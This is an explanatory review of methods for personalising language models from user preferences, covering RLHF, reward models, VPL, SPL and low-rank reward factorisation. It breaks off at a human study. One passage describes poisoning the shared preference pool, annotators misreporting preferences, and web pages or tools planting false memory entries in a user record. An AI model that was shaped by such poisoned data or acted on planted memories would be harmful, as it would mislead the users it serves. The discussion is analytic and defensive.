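# Inferring user preferences to personalise language models: methods, resistance to manipulation, and privacy

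## Preference data, reward models and the assumption of a single taste

A large language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but does not favour answers that people find useful. They therefore add a second round of training, in which people judge the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones people liked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard form produces one model with one manner for everybody. A personalised system also estimates a user's latent preference (what the user likes, which nobody observes directly) from what that user does and says, and changes the output to fit.

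### From comparisons to a trained model

Most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person chose.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 preference pairs.

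Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced. To fit it they need some rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

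In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Unchecked, this would carry the model towards odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strongly it is penalised. The exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that rearranges this solution to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio between its new and starting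 probabilities. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What one reward does to a divided population

Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and the answers are otherwise equally good. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these people's choices gives concise answers a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than detailed ones, since the logistic function of that gap is 0.6. The gap correctly describes the pooled choices.

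The trouble starts when the developers optimise it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1. Take 0.1, and a starting model that writes in both styles equally often. The odds of a concise answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so roughly 98% of answers come out concise. Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule, for RLHF and DPO alike: if a share p of people prefer a response, the best model under the objective produces it in proportion to its starting probability times p^(1/β). With an 80/20 split and the same β, the majority's response appears 99.9999% of the time. The 60/40 split would survive only at β = 1. (These figures describe the optimum, and a training run that stops early will fall short of it.)

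How much this matters depends on how preferences differ between users, which the pooled data do not show. A gap of 0.41 fits a population in which everyone slightly prefers concise answers and picks them six times in ten. It fits equally well a population in which 60% of users always pick the concise answer and 40% always pick the other. The push towards concise answers does almost no harm in the first population, but in the second it gives 40% of users the wrong answer nearly every time.

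There is an argument for the first reading. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If so, siding with the majority cleans up the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect no underlying preference. One common statistical remedy, which Liu, Shi and Sun review, gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the reward gap between two responses. This still assumes that all annotators share one reward, so if that reward favours concision, the model rates a person who consistently prefers detail as unreliable.

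The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So an average taste did carry over to new people, at least among contractors whom one team had hired and instructed. But most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, to save money, so the data cannot show whether a second person would have disagreed on those.

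*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulates the two-camps case with a third camp added. Of the 60 simulated raters, 20 favoured concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model matched the choices of the best-served group 56% of the time and those of the other two 40% and 41%, both worse than chance. Separate reward models for three inferred clusters raised the figures to between 64% and 73%. The experiment is very small, and the pooled model had hardly learned anything, since it was right only 47% of the time overall. The results therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is among real people.

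### Hidden context

The idea behind most personalised reward models is hidden context, which comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper defines it as any information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, their mood and the instruction they were following.

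One example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled data therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares most users a little reading but seriously harms low-income students, who may not learn about the aid.

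A person's utility is u(a, z), where a is the response and z the hidden context, but training fits a reward r(a) that does not depend on z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This rule ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 20. The mention raises average utility by 3.2 units, yet it loses four out of five direct comparisons with a response that omits it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

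Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in reward on the two parts separately, but 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected that information was missing without being told what it was. The distribution is hard to interpret, though. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that different combinations of mean and variance can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. Even a reliable distribution would show a developer only that people differ over a response, not where any given user stands.

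To personalise a model, the system has to group choices by the person who made them. It can then estimate z instead of treating it as a nuisance variable. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats the population as a set of types, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and defines the task as inferring a new person's reward from a few choices. The user latent is the vector that represents one user's inferred preferences, and variational inference is one way to compute it.

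### Fitting a person is a separate goal

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) defines a personalised model as one that learns from an individual end-user's own feedback to match that person's preferences, values or knowledge. This differs from representing a population well, though the two are easily confused. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three versions of that broader aim: covering the whole range of reasonable views, following a perspective on request, and giving answers in the same proportions as a population would.

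The 60/40 population shows how much these goals can differ. A model that always answers concisely suits 60% of users. A model that matches the population by answering concisely 60% of the time, whoever is asking, suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A model that uses each style half the time suits 50%. The more representative model therefore serves individuals slightly worse than the majority rule does, and getting well above 60% requires finding out who is asking. Conversely, Wu and Bodhwani argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that predicting individual preferences accurately does not establish that a system covers the views of a population.

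*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) warns that sorting users into groups risks profiling and stereotyping them, because it assumes that the members of a group are alike.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for adapting tone, length, format and technical level to each user while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for all. This partly answers the objection that nobody can audit a model that behaves differently for each user. She also claims that personalisation helps minorities without making things worse for the majority. That seems too strong, because a user whose preferences the system infers wrongly may get a worse answer than the default.

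### What a system can observe

Everything then rests on the evidence, and each kind has its own gap.

- A comparison feeds straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. It shows which of two responses a person took on one occasion, but not why. Someone who picks the shorter answer may have picked it because it was correct.
- An edit is richer, since the user has shown what a better version looks like. The passages left alone are ambiguous (the user may have liked them or just not bothered), and a corrected date is no evidence of taste.
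- Conversation is plentiful and costs the user no extra effort. Much of it concerns the task at hand, however, and as Gârbacea notes, the same person may want one kind of answer when exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.
- Past writing reveals vocabulary, expertise and style. How people write is still a doubtful guide to what they want to read, particularly outside their own field.
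- Stated wishes are the most precise evidence and the easiest for the user to check. They are also scarce: Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, observe that users are often reluctant to state their preferences, unable to put them into words, or unaware of them. What people ask for may also contradict what they go on to choose.

### The shared training pool and the user record

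A personalised system uses two sets of data. The shared training pool contains data from many users, and the developer uses it to learn what all users have in common. The user record contains one user's choices, messages and stored memories, from which the system infers that user's preferences.

The personalised reward can be written as r(x, y, z), where x is the prompt, y is the response and z is a latent variable for the user. The pool determines r, and the user's record determines z. The pool therefore also limits which differences between people the system can represent. If nobody in the pool disagreed about jokes, no value of z will represent a liking for them. For a new user, the system can hold r fixed and estimate z from a few choices, which is called few-shot adaptation. In some designs, the record determines more than z. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu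 and colleagues, 2025) contrasts designs in which all users share one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) with designs that train an adapter for each user, so that the record shapes part of the model itself. If a provider also copies user records into the pool, a single click can affect both r and z.

Anyone whose judgements the developer collects can corrupt the pool by submitting false preference pairs. Deliberately placing false data where a model will learn from it, or read it as true, is called poisoning, and poisoning the pool can affect the answers that every user gets. A few people may have a lot of influence. Kirk and colleagues cite one data set in which five contractors supplied half the data, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, under a Borda count, ordinary annotators can also have a reason to misreport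 their preferences, to pull the result their way. The developer can read the pool, and an outsider may be able to recover traces of it by probing the trained model. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on this leakage.

Fewer people can write to the user record, though more than the user might expect. Someone else with access to the account can, and if the system saves memories from material it has read, so can whoever wrote a web page or operates a connected tool. A false entry usually harms one person. The provider can read the record, as can anyone who breaks into the account or obtains the stored profile, and it may hold more than the user disclosed. Gârbacea notes that political views, health conditions and financial status can all be predicted from harmless-looking preferences about style and content, so a stranger could guess from the record that a user has an illness the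 user never mentioned.

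## Inferring a hidden preference variable from a user's choices

Suppose half of users want concise answers, half want detailed ones, and each user picks the kind they want 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the other answer may be better, or the user may click without reading. A concise choice has a probability of 0.8 if the user is the concise type and 0.2 if not, so it multiplies the odds that they are the concise type by 4. A detailed choice divides those odds by 4. After four concise choices and one detailed one, the odds that the user is the concise type are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

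Only the difference between the two counts matters, not the order of the choices. Even when the system is nearly certain of the user's type, the chance that the next choice is concise is only 79%, and further evidence could not raise it above 80%. After five choices, the system will favour the wrong type for about 6% of users, because they will have chosen against their type at least three times.

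The same calculation works for any number of types. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, write it as Bayes' rule:

P(type | choices) ∝ P(type) × P(choice 1 | type) × P(choice 2 | type) × …

The shared training pool is used to estimate what share of users belong to each type and how each type tends to choose, and the user record contains the individual's choices. If 60% of the pool preferred concise answers, the same five choices would give odds of 96 to 1 that the user prefers them too. But someone still has to define the types, and real tastes differ in many ways at once.

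### Variational Preference Learning

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) have the model learn how users differ during training. Their method, VPL, replaces the type with a user latent z, a vector of numbers with no preassigned meanings. In the language experiments, z contains 512 or 1,024 numbers.

An encoder computes z from the user's preference pairs. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. An attention layer then merges all the pairs, learning how much weight to give each. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every component of z, which together describe a Gaussian posterior, a bell curve over the values of z that remain plausible given the user's choices. This posterior corresponds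 to the 64-to-1 odds, and its width should reflect how much doubt remains.

The reward model then takes a new prompt-response pair s and a value of z drawn from that curve. It outputs a reward r(s, z), which goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

To adapt to a new user from a few choices, the system only has to run the encoder on those choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that this took 0.2 milliseconds per user once the language model had processed the text, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for three methods that fit each user by repeated small adjustments.

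The curve should narrow as the number of choices grows. VPL's attention layer has to learn this, but Lee and colleagues build it into their encoder, which gives each choice its own bell curve and multiplies the curves together. The precisions (one divided by the variance) therefore add up, so four equally informative choices give half the standard deviation of one. This rule ignores whether the choices agree. If the encoder gives every choice the same precision, four concise and four detailed choices produce as narrow a curve as eight concise ones, whereas in the two-type example they would bring the odds back to even.

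### The lower bound

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise the following quantity:

(average of log P(choices | z) over z drawn from q) − β × KL(q(z | user record) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's bell curve for the user, and p(z) is the prior, which describes what the system assumes before it has any choices. The prior is often a standard bell curve centred on zero. (This β is separate from the one that ties a language model to its starting point.)

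The first term is high when values of z drawn from q make the user's actual choices probable. It favours an encoder that extracts information about the user and a reward model that uses it. The second term is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises any departure from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each user a distinct code that fits the recorded choices, including their noise, but predicts new ones badly.

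Ideally, developers would maximise the probability of the choices averaged over every possible z, but with hundreds of dimensions nobody can compute that average exactly. When β is 1, the expression above is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, and it equals the logarithm when q is the exact Bayesian answer. In the two-type example, which is small enough to check, the probability of the five choices averaged over both types is 0.0416, and its natural logarithm is −3.18. With odds of 64 to 1 as q, the first term is −2.57 and the penalty is 0.61, and subtracting the penalty also gives −3.18.

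In the language experiments, the encoder receives some of a user's choices and the reward model predicts another. Poddar and colleagues found that with larger data sets they had to repeat each training pair four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's other choices.

### Unequal reward scales

Preference pairs give little information about how large one user's rewards should be compared with another's. A user who picks concise answers 80% of the time is assigned a reward gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 between the two styles, and one who picks them 99% of the time is assigned 4.60. The second user is more consistent, but may not care three times as much. If developers train one model on everybody's rewards, the users with large rewards dominate.

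To fix this, VPL replaces the raw reward with the average probability that, for this user, the response would beat others drawn from the data. The result always lies between 0 and 1. This amounts to a Borda count for each user separately, so it too ignores strength of preference. Poddar and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where each user wants a robot to reach a different spot. The robot succeeded more often with this method than with raw rewards or two simpler rescalings. In their language experiments they trained only reward models, so they did not test whether the rescaling helps a language model write for different users.

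### Asking the most informative questions

A choice between two equally long answers leaves the two-type odds where they were, so a system that can choose its questions should avoid such pairs. The usual measure of a question's value is its information gain:

I(answer; z) = H(z) − (average of H(z | answer) over the possible answers)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. At even odds, the uncertainty about the user's type is 1 bit, and asking the user to choose between a concise answer and a detailed one reduces it to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. At odds of 64 to 1, the same question gains only about 0.02 bits.

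VPL chooses one set of questions in advance and uses it for every user. It draws many candidate sets of pairs, computes how much the answers to each set would reveal about z, and keeps the most informative set. Poddar and colleagues report in their appendix that, in simulated robot tasks, about two chosen questions did as well as about eight random ones, but in their main text they report that choosing questions halved the number needed. They did not test the procedure on language models.

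Bose and colleagues chose each question based on the user's previous answers, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. They tested the method on simulated users who each cared about two to four criteria, such as tone or the use of examples, out of a much longer list. They scored the final responses from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user. Writing for the average user without asking anything scored between 72 and 82 depending on the subject, and asking five chosen questions raised this to between 77 and 87. Choosing questions at random required only about one more question to do as well. But when the team removed what the system had learned about which tastes go together, asking more questions barely improved on writing for the average user. This learned knowledge therefore contributed much more than the way the questions were selected.

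*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for when to stop asking questions. It values a question by how much it reveals about the answers to be predicted, rather than about z, since z may also hold details that never affect those answers. It stops once the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the first. On the World Values Survey, with real respondents from the United States and Britain, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept about 94% of the benefit of a respondent's full set of answers. That benefit is modest, since the encoder's predictions were 72.7% accurate with an average profile and 78.9% with the respondent's own. On a second survey, it asked a quarter of the questions and kept 62.5% of the benefit. These results cover only survey answers about values, and Xu and colleagues warn that stated values predict behaviour only modestly.

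### Accuracy on constructed users

VPL's language experiments used simulated users whose choices were based on GPT-4's ratings. Poddar and colleagues took these ratings from UltraFeedback, a public data set with separate scores for each response's helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They defined each user as someone who cares about one of these attributes and always picks the response with the higher score on it.

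When one type of user preferred helpfulness and the other honesty, VPL with GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.75% of choices, compared with 49.84% for a single reward model for all users. With the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 76.41% and 47.17%, from one training run. On a harder test with all four attributes, VPL with GPT-2 reached 61.49% and the single reward model 53.48%. Distributional Preference Learning, which predicts a spread of rewards but doesn't identify the user, did no better than the single reward model on either GPT-2 test.

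The two-type comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because the single reward's score of 50% follows from the design. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000 pairs, each with two opposite labels. On each pair, a single reward must be right for one user and wrong for the other. The experiment does show that the encoder can distinguish the two users and that the reward model can use the difference.

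A better comparison for VPL is a side experiment with only the honesty user. With no other users to confuse with this one, the single reward model was 77.04% accurate. VPL comes close to that accuracy with two user types but falls well short with four.

Identifying these users was also easier than it would be in practice. The encoder's example choices came from a fixed set of 100 pairs, or only 16 for Llama-2-7B, much like a standard questionnaire. Since the two types disagree on every pair and never choose against their preferences, one answer is in principle enough to tell them apart, whereas in the two-type example at the start of this section it gives odds of only 4 to 1.

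Poddar and colleagues list β as zero for the UltraFeedback runs, which removes the second term of the lower bound. Without that term, nothing stops the bell curve from becoming arbitrarily narrow, so there is little reason to treat its width in those runs as a measure of uncertainty.

VPL has nonetheless become a common starting point. It still outperformed the single reward when a quarter of a user's example labels were false. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts it to data that stay on users' devices.

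### Posterior collapse

A VPL reward model can also learn to ignore z, a failure known as posterior collapse. The encoder then gives every user the same bell curve, equal to the prior, and the system applies a single reward function to everyone. This failure was already known in variational autoencoders, from which VPL takes its encoder. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes text models that ignore their latent variables when the part that generates the text is flexible enough. Kim and Kim (2026) were the first to report it in preference learning, in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

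The two-type example shows why the penalty can lead to collapse. At odds of 64 to 1, knowing the user's type improves the log-probability of each further choice by about 0.17 on average, compared with a coin toss. The penalty for that knowledge is 0.61 at full weight, so the system scores better by learning nothing about the user unless it predicts at least four choices each time the penalty is applied.

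Developers therefore set β very low, but z can still collapse. Kim and Kim trained VPL with weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, and z collapsed at every setting on data with four user types. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest weight but not at one ten times larger, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

They suggest two other causes. The first is that z is unreliable early in training, because choices are noisy and a set of long texts is hard to compress into one vector, so the reward model learns to ignore z. The second is that the reward model also has the full text of the prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices without information about the user. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder gets no useful signal for improving, and even a tiny penalty is enough to pull z to the prior. In a run that collapsed, the encoder's output carried some signal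 at first, then drifted to the prior.

To test for collapse, they swap the chosen and rejected responses in each of one user's pairs and run the encoder again. In the two-type example, this turns odds of 64 to 1 into 1 to 64, so the log-odds change sign but keep their magnitude. They tried the swap on a toy data set about pets, in which some users prefer cats to dogs and others the reverse. In a VPL encoder that had not collapsed, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed encoder neither changed.

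### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim turned this mirror property into a training method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). Its first component adds a loss that is smallest when the swapped user's mean points in exactly the opposite direction and the variances match:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

μ is the mean and ℓ the logarithm of the variance, while cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The weight η sets how much the variance part counts.

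The second component reshapes the single-peaked bell curve into a distribution that can have several peaks. It does this with a flow, a short series of reversible steps that each shift and stretch z. The encoder's extra output c guides these steps and is split into two parts using c_swap, the same output for the swapped user. The part that changes sign when the users are swapped, ½(c − c_swap), controls only the shifting, while the part that stays the same, ½(c + c_swap), controls only the stretching. The third component uses z to rescale the response's vector directly, rather than placing z beside it as another input, so that a clear signal about the user can have a larger effect on the reward.

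One weakness is that swapping reverses every preference, including those that all users share. If a user likes concise, correct answers, their mirror image likes long, wrong ones. The encoder has to use part of z to tell the two apart, even though hardly any real user would prefer long, wrong answers.

The measured gains depend heavily on the data. These are the shares of choices that each method predicted correctly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, averaged over three runs, in the tests by Kim and Kim:

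| Data | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.74% | 75.33% | 100.0% |
| Two user types | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% |
| Four user types | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% |

With four types, SPL gains about five points over both alternatives and needs almost no extra computation. With two types, it gains about one point. These percentages cannot be compared with those from the original VPL experiments, even though the user types come from the same attributes. A single reward could not reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed on every pair, so these data must include many pairs on which the types agree.

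The two-type row also shows that avoiding collapse does not ensure better predictions. Kim and Kim count a component of z as active if its mean varies noticeably between users. About 91% of the components were active in VPL's runs on these data, yet VPL was no more accurate than the single reward. The encoder was responding to differences between records that did not help predict choices.

Most of SPL's improvement depends on the flow. On the four-type data, z still collapsed with the swap loss alone, and accuracy was 57.18%. Accuracy was 59.10% with the flow alone and 62.14% with both. Xu and colleagues added the swap loss to a VPL-style encoder without the flow, which may explain why z still collapsed in 6 of the 15 runs in their search for good settings. They chose 32 dimensions for z because all three runs of that size had worked.

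Preferences remain hard to infer from very short records. When Kim and Kim repeated the four-type test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 with two to four pairs per user instead of up to eight, SPL's lead over the single reward shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2.

An independent comparison is less favourable to VPL. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), personalised reward models are meant to predict preferences better than the base reward model on data sets of diverse preferences. One such data set is PRISM, which holds real people's ratings of chatbot conversations. When Lee and colleagues ran VPL on PRISM, it scored 59.2%, while a single reward model scored 60.1%. VPL also scored lower on their two other benchmarks, including one with simulated users of very diverse tastes, where it scored 86.6% and the single reward model 90.4%. Collapse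 alone would leave VPL level with the single reward model, so something else must also contribute to the gap of nearly four points.

Lee and colleagues blame VPL's method of inferring each user's preferences in isolation, although all users share one encoder, which learns from the whole pool. But VPL pulls every user towards the same central bell curve, however their tastes cluster. Lee and colleagues instead propose learning several bell curves from the pool, one for each common style of preference, and placing a new user among them. Someone with only three recorded choices can then benefit from the records of people who choose similarly.

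## Describing each user as a weighted mix of shared rewards

VPL's reward model may use the user latent in any way that training happens to find, or ignore it. A stricter design gives all users the same small set of base rewards, perhaps one for brevity and one for formality, and lets people differ only in the weight they put on each. User u's reward for response y to prompt x is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

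Here e(x, y) is an embedding, a list of numbers (often 4,096) that an existing reward model computes from the text. V is a table with one row for each number in the embedding and K columns. Multiplying the embedding by one column gives the response's score on one base reward, so e(x, y)ᵀV is a list of K scores. The user latent w_u contains K weights, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The developer learns V from the shared training pool and only w_u from the user record.

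*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from collaborative ranking, a technique used in recommender systems. The technique works with a table of rewards that has a row for every user and a column for every item. Each user has compared only a few items, so most of the table is blank. But if every row is a mix of the same K rows, the table has low rank, and a small part of it can be enough to fill in the rest. With language models, the items are all possible pairs of prompt and response, which are too many to list, so *LoRe* replaces the K shared rows with functions that can score any pair.

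With eight base rewards and 1,000 users, this method learns 40,768 parameters, compared with about 4.1 million if each user had a separate reward built on the same embeddings.

The tradeoff is that every user's taste has to be a fixed mix of the base rewards. Someone who likes medium-length answers is hard to describe with a brevity score alone, because the reward then only rises or only falls as answers get shorter. The pool would need another base reward that peaks at medium length. PAL, a rival method, gives each user an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it, which seems to suit such tastes better. Someone who wants short factual answers and long recipes is easier to describe. The embedding covers both the prompt and the response, so a single base reward can favour brevity for some prompts and detail for others.

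### Fitting a new user

Once the developer has fixed V, the only unknowns for a new user are the K weights. Write d₁ for the difference between two responses' scores on the first base reward, d₂ for the difference on the second, and so on. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(the user chooses A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K)

This is logistic regression. Fitting it is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

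In one example, the two base rewards are brevity and formality, and a user has made eight choices between two responses. The responses in each pair differ by one unit on both scores.

| Pair shown | Times shown | Times the user chose the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and formal, against long and casual | 5 | 4 |
| Brief and casual, against long and formal | 3 | 2 |

When the brief answer is also the formal one, the reward gap is the sum of the two weights. The user chose the brief answer four times out of five in this case, so the best estimate of the sum is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. When the brief answer is the casual one, the gap is the brevity weight minus the formality weight, estimated at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Solving for the two weights gives about 1.04 for brevity and 0.35 for formality.

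The weights also let the model predict how the user will handle trade-offs they never faced. If one answer is one unit briefer but two units less formal than another, its reward is higher by 1.04 − 0.69 = 0.35, and the model predicts that the user will choose it 59% of the time.

With eight choices, the standard error of each weight is still about 0.83, which is too large to establish whether this user likes formality at all. If the user had chosen the brief, formal answer all five times, the best-fitting sum of the weights would be infinite. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty on large weights, which pulls them towards zero. A new user with no recorded choices then gets weights of exactly zero, as if they had no preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition* avoids this by adding a personal deviation to weights that all users share. Lee and colleagues keep the base rewards but use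 an encoder to infer a distribution over the new user's weights, as VPL does for z.

The number of choices that counts as "a few" varies a good deal. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new users with nine choices per user on one data set, 50 on another and an average of fewer than four on a third. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a later method for adapting to unseen users, also uses 50 on the data set of Reddit summaries.

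A regression this small works only if the base rewards capture what people disagree about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same architecture in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* and tested this. Their simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model did not receive these properties and had to learn its own base rewards from the users' choices. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their further choices correctly. Barreto and colleagues then took an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who had made which choice, and refitted its last layer to each new user in the same way. The refitted model did no better than the original. So labels identifying who made each choice are essential for learning the base rewards as well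 as for fitting the weights.

### How PReF learns its base rewards

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF. PReF has to learn the base rewards and the training users' weights together, which is much harder than fitting the weights for one new user. The two unknowns are multiplied together, so there are many local optima and the result depends on where training starts.

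PReF therefore begins with a rough solution. It arranges the pool as a table with one row per user and one column per response pair, and enters 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if not. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the rank-K table closest to this one in squared error, which gives K weights for each user and K score differences for each pair. The zeros and ones only roughly approximate choice probabilities, but the SVD still captures the broad patterns of agreement.

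Next, PReF trains a small language model to predict those score differences from the text, so that it can score responses outside the table. It then adjusts this model and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points, the results varied more if they left out either the SVD or the penalty. Without the SVD, the results varied most for new users.

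The table needs many people to judge the same pairs, but few public data sets include such shared judgements. In PRISM, different users' prompts do not overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate users for two data sets. For the first, Attributes, they simulated 84 users, each with two of 14 traits, such as preferring verbose, informal or humorous answers. All 84 judged the same 100 pairs. For the second, they simulated PRISM's participants from their real profiles and collected 50 judgements per pair. They used eight base rewards for Attributes and six for PRISM, where using more than six brought little improvement with 40 answers per user.

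On these simulated users, sharing the base rewards paid off. A reward model trained on one person's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, and PReF needed about 25 times fewer. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes, with a language model judging how often each method's responses beat unpersonalised ones:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
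|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF with five answers but stops improving after ten. PReF refits its weights to all the evidence each time, whereas VPL relies on how its encoder learned to interpret a set of choices.

### How PReF chooses its questions

PReF asks about the pair whose outcome its current estimate leaves most uncertain. To measure this it keeps a running total of information about the weights:

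H = β × I + the sum, over past comparisons, of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here d is the list of score differences in a comparison, p is the predicted probability of the choice, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both choices are equally likely, so a comparison adds the most information when its outcome was hard to predict. PReF then looks for the pair with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which is the pair about which past comparisons provide the least information.

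For the user with eight choices, the five brief-and-formal comparisons contribute 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.80 units of information about the sum of the two weights, and the three brief-and-casual comparisons contribute 3 × ⅔ × ⅓ ≈ 0.67 units about their difference. Because there is less information about the difference, PReF would ask about it next by generating another brief, casual answer and a long, formal one for the user to compare.

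In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. This advantage is much bigger than in the cold-start experiments described earlier, perhaps because the system in those experiments had already learned which tastes go together. PReF's penalty pulls each weight towards zero separately, without using any information about which tastes go together.

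### PReF's test with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, although their breakdown of the results covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two answers and could choose either answer or neither. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the person's weights. The last 15 were the test. Their prompts were drawn at random, and the volunteers did not know about the change.

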